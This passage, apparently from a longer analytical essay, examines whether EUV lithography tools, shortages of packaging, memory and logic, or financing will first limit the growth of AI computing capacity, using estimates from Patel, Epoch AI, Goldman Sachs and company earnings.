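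Something similar happened at ASML with immersion tools, the older machines that print coarser layers. ASML expected much lower demand for them during 2025, so it was making them slowly at the start of 2026, just as orders recovered. It then had to speed up again to deliver about as many as the year before.

ASML's view of EUV demand also changed quickly. In July 2026, Fouquet told an analyst that the company was meeting demand, though he added that demand was still changing. By October, the company said it was not meeting demand. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that customers keep raising their forecasts.

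But this also suggests the discounting is getting weaker. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in July that the company was preparing to expand before it had the orders, according to Benzinga. Some customers now want to order for 2029 and even 2030. ASML has also negotiated higher prices, which will take full effect from 2028, according to its *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). These should make expansion more attractive. The difficulty of making mirrors will last longer than disbelief in AI demand, so it is the stronger part of the case.

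### Which numbers matter most

All the main inputs are estimates, and the speed of the tools is the least certain. Patel's estimate of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the 230 that ASML advertises. Some of the difference arises because ASML quotes speeds for a fixed dose of light, 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and layers that need more light take longer.

According to an analysis on the industry site SemiWiki, EUV tools either stand idle more than 60% of the time or often average fewer than 40 wafers an hour, so output could be lower still. At 40 wafers an hour, the ceiling would fall from 200 gigawatts to about 107, whereas at ASML's advertised speed it would be over 600. If idle time is the explanation, chipmakers could print far more wafers without buying new tools.

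Patel's figure for the number of wafers Rubin needs per gigawatt also looks high. A gigawatt of computing equipment holds about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, each with two large dies. About 60 dies of the largest printable size fit on a wafer, so 16,000 wafers would be enough if no dies were faulty. Patel's figure for Rubin is more than three times that. Faulty dies explain part of the difference, as do the ordinary processors and network chips that Nvidia also makes at 3 nanometres. If the true number were 30,000 wafers, a gigawatt would need 1.5 million passes instead of 2 million, and the ceiling would rise to about 267 gigawatts.

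The ceiling would also fall if wafers needed more EUV passes. Memory makers are using EUV for more of their layers, according to ASML. If each memory wafer needed seven passes instead of about five, the ceiling would fall to around 170 gigawatts. Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* reports that ASML also expects more EUV layers in future generations of logic chips. High-NA, a newer type of EUV tool, prints finer patterns and could replace three passes with one. But TSMC only plans to use it in volume from around 2030, so it will have little effect on the ceiling before then.

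Building new tools faster would raise the limit only modestly, because so many tools already exist. ASML is studying whether it can build about 110 in 2028. If it kept raising output by 30% a year until 2030, there would be about 860 tools instead of 700, which would raise the limit by 23%, to around 246 gigawatts.

Newer tools are also faster, so counting tools understates the growth in capacity. According to Benzinga, Dassen estimated that making 30% more tools in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the tools shipped in 2026.

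### When would the limit start to matter?

AI seems to use only a modest part of the world's EUV capacity so far. Patel expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, making the chips for it would take 70 tools, or about a quarter of those already in use. The share would probably be higher if data centres in other countries were included. The estimate is rough because most of the new US data centres will use older chips than Rubin.

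This fits poorly with Patel's claim that almost no capacity is left to take from phones and PCs. Both could be true for a while, because many of the tools are in fabs that make memory or other generations of logic. TSMC can't make a 3-nanometre Nvidia chip on a 2-nanometre production line, but over several years Nvidia could design chips for those lines, and manufacturers could convert some of them.

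The date when tools become the limit therefore depends on how fast demand grows and what share of the tools AI can get. If the AI capacity added each year grew by 70% annually, in line with the recent growth in Nvidia's AI sales, it would rise from 20 gigawatts in 2026 to about 58 in 2028, 98 in 2029 and 167 in 2030. On Patel's assumptions, all the world's tools could support about 145 gigawatts in 2028, 170 in 2029 and 200 in 2030. AI would therefore reach the limit in 2029 if it got half of the tools, but would stay below it through 2030 if it got all of them.

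The combined power draw of the chips Nvidia sold each year grew 2.2 times a year between 2023 and 2025. If growth continued at that rate, AI would need 213 gigawatts' worth of chips in 2029, more than all the lithography tools could supply. Patel's date of 2028 or 2029 is therefore plausible if growth stays that fast or if other products keep about half the tools, but it is too early if growth slows to 70% a year and AI can take over most of the tools.

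### What could prove the view wrong

Patel expected ASML to make only a little over 100 EUV tools a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion. That prediction already looks doubtful, because ASML may pass that number in 2028. This would mainly weaken the claim that ASML's suppliers can't speed up, since the ceiling would still rise only slowly.

Data centres will provide another test. If chips are the limit in 2028 and 2029, there should be finished buildings with working power connections but too few chips to fill them. Warehouses full of chips that can't be used for lack of electricity would count against the view. So would many idle EUV tools while AI chips were still scarce, because something else, such as packaging or space in fabs, would then have to be causing the shortage.

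The growth of computing power should eventually be the clearest test of this view. On Patel's figures, the number of EUV tools would be growing about 17% a year by 2030. Computing power per watt improves by about 32% a year. Once AI could take no more tools from other products, the computing power sold each year would grow by a factor of about 1.17 × 1.32 ≈ 1.5, down from 2.5 now. If each tool's output also kept rising 20% a year, the factor would be about 1.85. If the factor stayed near 2.5 even after AI could take no more tools, that would show the limit was much looser than Patel thinks.

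## The view that shortages get worked around

Patel's calculation uses a fixed number of wafers and EUV passes per gigawatt. Other people expect shortages to ease as higher prices bring in new capacity, drive some buyers away and give engineers a reason to use less of the scarce input. A forecast that only counts machines omits these responses, so it tends to predict a limit too early.

The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast put to Patel the argument that people had announced one limit to AI computing after another, and the industry had found a way round each one. When grid connections ran short, for example, developers installed gas turbines on site.

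The growth figures support the host. Packaging held back chip production in 2023, yet the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold that year. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, despite shortages of power, memory and now logic chips. The shortages may have slowed growth, but they didn't stop it.

### Packaging, then memory, then logic

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's advanced packaging, HBM and leading-edge logic went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. These shares allow a closer test of the view that shortages get worked around, because AI chip companies can outbid other buyers for an input only if other buyers are still using some of it. Once AI chips use nearly all of an input, their production can grow only as fast as the supply of that input, unless each chip needs less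 of it.

In late 2024 and early 2025 the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC responded by expanding it. Based on the midpoints of the ranges Epoch AI uses, capacity rose from 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. It grew almost fivefold in two years, so a forecast based on 2023 capacity would have been badly wrong. The shortage eased, and the four designers' share fell to 80–85%.

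Memory then ran short. The four designers' share of HBM jumped in early 2025, and by the second half of the year they were using nearly all of it. Their new chips needed more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The designers also gained supply when US export controls closed the Chinese market, to which Samsung alone had shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks in December 2024. They can't gain supply this way again, because hardly any other HBM buyers are left.

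Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV tools for them. These offers fit the view that shortages get worked around, but new memory fabs will add little supply before late 2027 or 2028.

Standard DRAM is a poor substitute for HBM. It holds three to four times as many bits per wafer, but a processor connects to its memory along its edges, where space is limited. By Patel's figures, one stack of the newest HBM transfers 2,048 bits at a time, 10 billion times a second, or about 2.5 terabytes a second. Standard DRAM along the same length of edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less, and the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

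Logic was less of a problem in 2024 and 2025, because AI chips used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers. That changed in 2026, when Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process or expanded production there. According to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026), TSMC was making 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month by the second quarter and still couldn't meet demand.

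The relief in packaging didn't last either. In March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) still described packaging as easing, partly because TSMC saw no point in building more packaging capacity than its wafer supply could use. By July, TSMC was calling its packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and packaging all in short supply.

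Simultaneous shortages are harder to work around, because fixing one doesn't increase chip output until the others ease too. Packaging still has the most alternatives. Nvidia has used the packaging firm Amkor for some H200s, and Google and Amazon are adopting a rival packaging technology from Intel to different degrees. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts the lead time for packaging equipment at eight months, which is long for that industry but much shorter than building a fab takes.

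### How far AI can outbid phones and PCs

Outbidding other customers works only until AI has taken most of the wafers. As an illustration, suppose AI starts with 11% of leading-edge wafers, its use grows 85% a year and total capacity grows 20%. AI's share then multiplies by 1.85 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 1.54 each year, so

years until AI uses half = ln(50 ÷ 11) ÷ ln(1.54) ≈ 3.5

After that, AI could double its share only once more.

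The 20% looks too low. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 2.5 million leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of 53%. Some of this increase probably came from filling existing lines. The fourth quarter of 2025 was only 30% above the same quarter of 2024. Epoch AI also calculates wafer numbers from TSMC's revenue at fixed prices, so a price rise would be counted as extra wafers.

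The 85% figure is close to the recent growth in the number of dies Nvidia sells, but it was too high for the four designers together in 2025. Their share of total wafer output was about 11% in both years, so their wafer use grew only about as fast as that output.

The 11% starting share, however, is out of date. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures include the ordinary processors and network chips that AI data centres need, so they aren't directly comparable with the 11%. At TSMC's mid-2026 rate of about 2 million 3-nanometre wafers a year, 60% is 1.2 million. If 5-nanometre output stays near its 2025 level of 2.4 million, those 1.2 million wafers would be about a quarter of the leading-edge total, before counting the many AI chips still made at 5 nanometres.

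The table shows when AI would reach half of capacity if its use grew 85% a year.

| Growth of total capacity | Starting from 11% in 2025 | Starting from 25% in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 3.5 years (end of 2028) | 1.6 years (early 2028) |
| 30% a year | 4.3 years (late 2029) | 2.0 years (mid-2028) |
| 53% a year | 8.0 years (2033) | 3.6 years (early 2030) |

The right-hand column is the better guide because it reflects the move to 3 nanometres and includes everything an AI data centre needs from the same fabs. I expect the 53% to be hard to sustain, which suggests 2028.

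There is also less capacity left to take from phones than the 11% suggested. Chiam and colleagues expect phones to use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Redirecting a quarter of those wafers could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, if memory and packaging were available. At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, all 437,000 wafers would supply about 8 gigawatts, compared with the 20 gigawatts he expects the United States to add in 2026.

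High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and phones brought in 21%, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*. If high-performance computing took over the whole phone business, its revenue would grow by 31%, but that gain could happen only once. Apple, long TSMC's most important customer, had already fallen from a peak of 25% of TSMC's revenue to 20% in 2025, according to Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Apple-TSMC*.

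TSMC also doesn't allocate capacity by price alone, because early commitments like Nvidia's count too. Price plays a larger role in allocating memory, and higher memory prices indirectly reduce demand for logic chips. The 12 gigabytes of memory in an iPhone used to cost about $50 and now cost about $150. Cheaper phones have less profit to absorb such an increase, so their makers sell fewer of them and need fewer processors.

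Patel thinks phone sales could fall from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026. His colleagues' base case, published the same month, was that shipments of consumer devices would fall by only 10–15%, so his estimate may be too pessimistic.

Falling phone sales free less memory for AI than they seem to. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% drop in consumer shipments would free as many bits of memory as nearly 80% of the HBM needed in 2026. But a bit of HBM takes up three to four times as much wafer as a bit of standard memory, so the same wafers would yield only 20–27% more HBM. Memory makers may also not want to switch, because standard memory has become so expensive that it earns about as much as HBM does under existing contracts, or more. High prices for standard memory then draw capacity away from AI chips until AI companies agree to pay more.

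### Getting more from each wafer

Better chip designs are an alternative to more factories because they get more computing power from each wafer. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips are both made with TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents but has two dies, so each die has only about 1.25 times the computing power of an H100, which is a Hopper chip. Most of the improvement per chip came from using twice as much silicon, which does not relieve a shortage of wafers.

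The gain in useful work can be much larger. Patel says Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as Hopper when running certain large Chinese models at 100 tokens a second for each user. Blackwell's faster connections let 72 chips work closely together, which helps most when a large model has to answer quickly. The gain would be smaller for many other tasks.

Lower precision is another way to get more from a chip. A model is mostly a long list of numbers, and storing each one with fewer bits makes it quicker to fetch and multiply. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 1,000 at 8 bits and 500 at 4 bits, so halving the precision also halves the time needed to read them from memory.

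Nvidia has already used much of this gain. It optimised the A100 for 16-bit numbers, Hopper for 8-bit and Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four, so each further cut makes it harder to keep the model accurate. There may be one more halving, but there can't be many.

AI companies could also get more work out of their chips by serving customers more slowly. A chip that handles more requests together answers each one more slowly but produces more tokens in total. Patel estimates that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model by a factor of four or five by running it at half the speed. He says customers don't want this, because a task that takes hours would then take a day. But he is judging by current prices, and some customers would probably accept the delay if the fast version became expensive enough.

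### Keeping old chips in use

The investor Michael Burry has argued that AI chips lose their value within about three years, because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. Patel calculates that, on this reasoning, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027 if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted.

Some AI companies have signed contracts of two to three years to rent H100s at up to $2.40 an hour each. New chips are scarce, so the rent depends on how much an H100 can earn, and it can earn more now because it runs better and more efficient models. Owning one costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, so owners have good reason to keep it running.

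This supports the claim that high prices extend the life of old equipment, but longer use can only soften a slowdown, not prevent one, because new chips provide most of the computing power in a fast-growing stock. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than five years old provide at most (1 ÷ 2.5)^5 ≈ 1% of the total. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, they would provide at most 13%.

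### Making AI chips in older fabs

TSMC is already converting 5-nanometre tools and shifting work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines to relieve the 3-nanometre shortage, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). These conversions add 3-nanometre wafers but reduce output of older ones, so they stop helping when the older lines are full or gone.

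The podcast's host went further and suggested designing new AI chips for 7-nanometre fabs. Chinese manufacturers print such chips without EUV tools, so this would avoid part of the limit Patel describes. The host guessed that the world can make about 150,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, similar to 3-nanometre capacity. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the B100 a little over 1,000 trillion, but some of that difference comes from design rather than smaller transistors. The host reasoned that if an older wafer did half as much work as a newer one, these fabs might support another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

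That range looks too high even before considering performance. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 1.8 million wafers a year would support about 33 gigawatts, and only if every existing customer gave up its share.

Patel's main objection is that counting operations ignores communication between chips. Large models don't fit on one chip, and DeepSeek split one across 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and only about 0.1 terabytes a second between racks. Chips with larger transistors have less computing power, so the model has to be spread over more of them, and more of its data has to travel over the slower links.

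He supports this with the 20-fold gap between Hopper and Blackwell, which is much larger than the factor of two or three expected from operation counts. The comparison shows that communication matters a great deal, but it doesn't measure the penalty for going back to 7 nanometres, because Hopper and Blackwell use the same family of processes. A new 7-nanometre chip could copy some of Blackwell's improvements, such as joining several dies in one package. Patel accepts this but says other improvements wouldn't carry over. The penalty is probably larger than the host's factor of two, but nobody in the discussion had a good estimate of it.

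Older chips would also need memory and packaging. If each one does less work, it wastes HBM that a better processor could have used. When memory and packaging are scarce, as they were in late 2026, making more 7-nanometre AI chips could reduce the total amount of useful work. Using older chips makes more sense if EUV tools become the main limit. On Patel's figures, a gigawatt of chips with 7-nanometre logic would need about 0.8 million EUV passes, all for memory, instead of 2 million. He thinks this shift could happen if computing power became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity.

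### How much time the workarounds buy

A one-off gain only postpones a shortage. If demand for computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the delay in years is ln(gain) ÷ ln(2.5). The table applies this formula to the workarounds above. Each row assumes that nothing else runs short.

| One-off workaround | Gain | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Running models at half the speed (inference only) | 4 to 5 times | 18 to 21 months |
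| Halving precision once more, if that doubles output | 2 times | 9 months |
| Adding all 7-nanometre wafers to all 3-nanometre wafers, at half the output each | 1.5 times | 5 months |
| The same, at a tenth of the output each | 1.1 times | 1 month |
| Moving TSMC's whole phone business to computing | 1.31 times | 4 months |
| Keeping chips for more than five years | 1.01 times | 4 days |

Of the main workarounds, companies can repeat only two, building more capacity and improving chip designs. Packaging capacity has grown quickly several times in a row, though growth slowed from 2.6-fold in 2024 to 1.9-fold in 2025. Leading-edge wafer output grew by 30–53% in 2025, depending on the measure. The computing power of the average Nvidia die rose about 20% a year between 2023 and 2025. Together, the wafer and die gains would let AI computing power grow roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times a year once AI could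 take no more wafers from other products. The move to 3 nanometres should raise the gain per die for a while, but that gain would have to be much larger than before to keep growth at 2.5 times a year.

The outlook is better for running agents. If the recent 1.8-fold yearly gain in agent work per H100-equivalent continued, capacity for agents would still grow about threefold a year. But much of that gain depends on HBM, which has few good substitutes.

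## The view that money runs out first

More fabs and data centres would eventually relieve most shortages, but somebody has to pay for them. In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that AI investment was already so large that it could not keep growing at its recent pace for more than a few years unless AI first made the economy grow much faster.

### How large AI investment already is

Hyperscalers' capital expenditure has grown about 70% a year since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The trend held in the first quarter of 2026, when the companies spent $156.1 billion against a projection of $155.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In its May analysis, Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

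Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) reached the same total with a more detailed calculation. Its economists took the $794 billion that analysts expected hyperscalers to spend and subtracted what those companies spent in 2022, because they judged that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. They then added spending by private companies and by firms outside the United States.

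They placed $581 billion of the total in the United States, or 1.8% of the country's GDP. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses national statistics and reaches a similar figure, putting investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share of 0.7%. That figure combines data centre construction, networking equipment and companies' spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend.

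### The room left for OpenAI and Anthropic

Epoch AI's argument starts from the fact that the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI chips. It estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Its later figures for the two companies add up to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. That is 18% of the total if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and 24% if they take two.

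The two companies can therefore grow faster than the chip industry for a while by renting chips that would otherwise have done something else, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Suppose they have 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year, while the total triples. Their share then multiplies by 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33 a year, so

years to double their share = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.33 ≈ 2.4

Epoch AI rounds this to two and a half years. Within five years the two companies would have about 80% of the total, and soon afterwards they could grow no faster than the total.

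That date now looks too late. If growth in the total stock settles at 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has since measured for chip sales, the two companies' share grows 1.6-fold a year and reaches 80% around the end of 2028. In practice they would run short of available chips earlier, because Google and Meta need many of their own to choose which adverts and videos to show, and other customers have long contracts. But OpenAI's plans for 2027 imply slightly slower growth than before, which would make the date later.

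### What it would cost to keep quadrupling

Once the leading developers use most of the chips, their computing power can quadruple every year only if the world's does. With price-performance improving 30% a year,

growth in spending = 4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1 times a year

Epoch AI wrote that capex would have to "more than double" annually, but by its own price-performance figure, capex would have to triple. The first year would be harder still, because annual additions to a stock that has been growing 2.5-fold a year must rise fivefold for the stock to quadruple.

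The table starts from $1 trillion in 2026 and leaves out that extra jump. Goldman Sachs' figures imply world output of about $111 trillion in 2026, and the table assumes output grows 5% a year, including inflation.

| Year | Flow of computing power grows 2.5 times a year | 2.5 times until 2028, then 4 times | 4 times from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion (0.9% of world output) | $1.0 trillion (0.9%) | $1.0 trillion (0.9%) |
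| 2027 | $1.9 trillion (1.6%) | $1.9 trillion (1.6%) | $3.1 trillion (2.6%) |
| 2028 | $3.7 trillion (3.0%) | $3.7 trillion (3.0%) | $9.5 trillion (7.7%) |
| 2029 | $7.1 trillion (5.5%) | $11 trillion (8.9%) | $29 trillion (23%) |
| 2030 | $14 trillion (10%) | $35 trillion (26%) | $90 trillion (66%) |

The middle column is closest to Epoch AI's argument. Its figure for 2030 is 26% of world output, which is about as much as the world now invests in all buildings, machines and infrastructure combined, and more than borrowing could plausibly cover.

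The left-hand column matters more because it needs no assumption about OpenAI or Anthropic. Goldman Sachs says investment in earlier technologies of this kind peaked at 2–5% of GDP. If computing power keeps growing at its present rate, AI investment would rise above that range in 2029.

Money could therefore run short at about the same time as lithography tools. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, and Jensen Huang has said it can reach $50 billion. At those prices, the 200 gigawatts a year that Patel estimates the tools could support in 2030 would cost $7.6–10 trillion, or 6–7% of world output. If investors spent no more than 5% of world output, they could pay for 135–175 gigawatts a year. Patel expects higher costs. The AI Corner quotes him as saying that 100 gigawatts a year would take $7–10 trillion, because companies also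 have to build power plants and data centres well ahead of the chips.

Wall Street expects much less than this. The analysts' forecasts in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rise from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion through 2030. That would pay for only 24 to 32 gigawatts in 2030, far less than ASML's tools could support. But analysts have been much too cautious so far. Their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

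### From cash flow to borrowing

Until recently, hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before any investment. In June, Epoch AI compared capital expenditure (capex) with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Capex had been growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

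If both trends continued, the companies would need outside money for 28% of their capex one year after the crossing, 48% after two years and 62% after three. They would need more if they also paid dividends.

The five companies' spending overtook the cash from their operations at roughly the expected time, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* after the third-quarter results. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of capex in the quarter at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 84% more than a year earlier. Free cash flow, what remains of operating cash flow after capex, was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion.

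It was negative in the quarter itself at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Epoch AI's trends had suggested that Alphabet and Meta would not reach this point until 2027. Part of Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall came from a European Commission fine and from stocking up on TPU systems to sell, which may not happen every quarter.

All five companies remain profitable, and a server bought today reduces profit gradually over its useful life. But the companies increasingly depend on investors and lenders. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and that Amazon sold bonds.

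Companies can postpone paying for data centres by leasing them. EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* puts Meta's future data centre leases at $279 billion, up 53% in one quarter. Meta is also paying 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will start leasing them in 2028 and 2029.

Alphabet has committed to spend even more. At the end of September it had purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations. The total is more than five times its planned capex for 2026. Such commitments help suppliers expand by reducing the risk of building for orders that never come. They also make it harder for Alphabet to cut back if its customers buy less than it expected.

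### What the companies plan for 2027

The four companies plan to spend a total of $720–740 billion in 2026. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet says its capital spending will "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars.

Even that would be a slowdown, since an increase from $730 billion to $1 trillion is 37% growth, about half the recent rate. With the usual gain in price-performance, the computing power these companies buy would grow about 1.8-fold rather than 2.5-fold. The gain may be smaller than usual, since Amazon blamed expensive memory when it raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion.

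So far, the large companies have run into supply shortages before running short of money. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

### Anthropic as a test case

AI developers have a much shorter record than hyperscalers, so lending to them is a harder test of investors' willingness to fund AI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's financing of a $50 billion plan for US computing infrastructure. Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify almost $50 billion of debt behind the plan, and lenders had agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

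The chips and the buildings have separate loans. For the chips, lenders led by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy over one gigawatt of Google TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the machines. Broadcom, which profits from the sale, has promised to cover remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

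| Part of the chip debt | Amount | Broadcom's support | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Yes | 1 percentage point above US government bonds |
| A2 | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| B | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

Lenders in part B wanted 2.75 points more than those in A2. Broadcom's promise explains only some of the difference, because B is also repaid last.

Five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to construct buildings for 1.43 gigawatts of data centre capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the space to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack fails to pay. The two kinds of debt total about $45 billion per gigawatt, within the range of cost estimates above, so Anthropic seems to have needed little of its own cash.

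Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and there is good evidence for this in deals of this size. Lenders took $4.5 billion of risk without Broadcom's help. Raising the interest rate on the whole $34.5 billion by three percentage points would add about $1 billion a year, a small part of Anthropic's computing bill.

It is much less clear that lenders could repeat the deal at the scale the industry wants. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, the chips alone would need up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion of it. Broadcom's AI chip revenue is around $22 billion a quarter, so a promise that large would not reassure lenders much. A slump that stopped Anthropic from paying would probably also hit Broadcom and Google, just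 when lenders needed their support.

Money is already scarce for smaller borrowers. The Information called capital, "not compute", the main bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies have no advertising or software business to pay for their chips, so a shortage of money would affect them first.

The August study does not contradict the May analysis, because they cover different years. One company could easily raise tens of billions in 2026 even if the whole industry would struggle to raise several trillion in 2029.

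### Can AI revenue support the spending?

Investors will keep paying if they expect AI to earn enough. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to You and Bye. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. The total is slightly inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

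That is now roughly enough to cover the two companies' computing bills of about $90 billion a year. The companies also have other costs, such as staff, but investors no longer pay most of the computing bills.

For the industry as a whole, the sums are less comfortable. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment since 2022 will reach $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. Alphabet says servers and networking equipment make up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure and last around six years, while data centres last between seven and forty. If the data centres last twenty years on average,

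annual loss of value = 0.65 ÷ 6 + 0.35 ÷ 20 ≈ 12.6%

or about $225 billion a year on $1.8 trillion. The whole generative AI market brings in a little under $200 billion a year, before paying for electricity or staff. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because many of the chips improve adverts and recommendations, and that income doesn't count as generative AI revenue.

If Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2027 is right, about $1.5 trillion of investment would be added, raising annual depreciation to around $415 billion. Generative AI revenue would have to roughly double to keep up, which would be slower than its recent growth but extraordinary for almost any other industry of this size.

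Revenue growth may already be slowing. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled their combined revenue in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double it again. You and Bye warn against reading much into this, because the reported dates and amounts are uncertain. They also point out that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would be as large as today's world economy in about six years. Growth in both revenue and investment therefore has to slow at some point, unless the economy changes drastically.

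### The case that the returns will disappoint

Sceptics doubt that the revenue will come in time. In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) said that analysts "cannot yet draw a line between AI investments and appreciable returns", even though demand for AI capacity exceeded supply. The two are compatible, because a shortage shows that customers want more computing at today's prices, but not that those prices will pay for the equipment over its lifetime.

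Hyperscalers planned to add $2 trillion of AI assets by 2030, according to a December 2025 analysis by the research firm BCA, reproduced by IEEE ComSoc (2025). If these assets lost 20% of their value a year, the hyperscalers' annual depreciation cost would be $400 billion, "more than their combined profits in 2025".

BCA's 20% depreciation rate is higher than the 12.6% that Alphabet's figures suggest, but its $2 trillion estimate of assets is now far too low. Hyperscalers would spend almost that much in 2026 and 2027 alone, according to forecasts that Vanguard reports. If they spend the same share on servers as Alphabet does, and servers last six years, their servers would lose roughly $600 billion of value a year by 2030. The updated figures therefore strengthen BCA's argument, unless profits also grow a lot.

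In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach compares the spending to "a leveraged buyout of the future". In a leveraged buyout, investors borrow to buy a company and rely on its income to repay the debt. Dubach asks what happens if the cost of running AI models falls 100-fold before the equipment has paid for itself. Cheaper AI might attract so many more users that total revenue still rises. High rents also protect owners of old chips for now, but they would lose much of that protection if chipmakers caught up with demand.

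The businesses that fund the build-out are also growing more slowly. According to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026), Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter, its slowest rate since the company began reporting it separately in 2022. Sales in its own online shops grew only 2%, partly because an annual sale took place earlier than the year before. Cloud services grew much faster, with revenue from Microsoft's Azure up 48% to $33.2 billion, and Amazon thinks its cloud business can grow over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Whether the investment pays off increasingly depends on cloud customers, many of which are AI companies that need investors' money.

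Sceptics can expect the money to run out first and still think AI is useful. Investors in the railway and telecom booms lost money on equipment that later proved valuable.

### Why chip shares fell in October 2026

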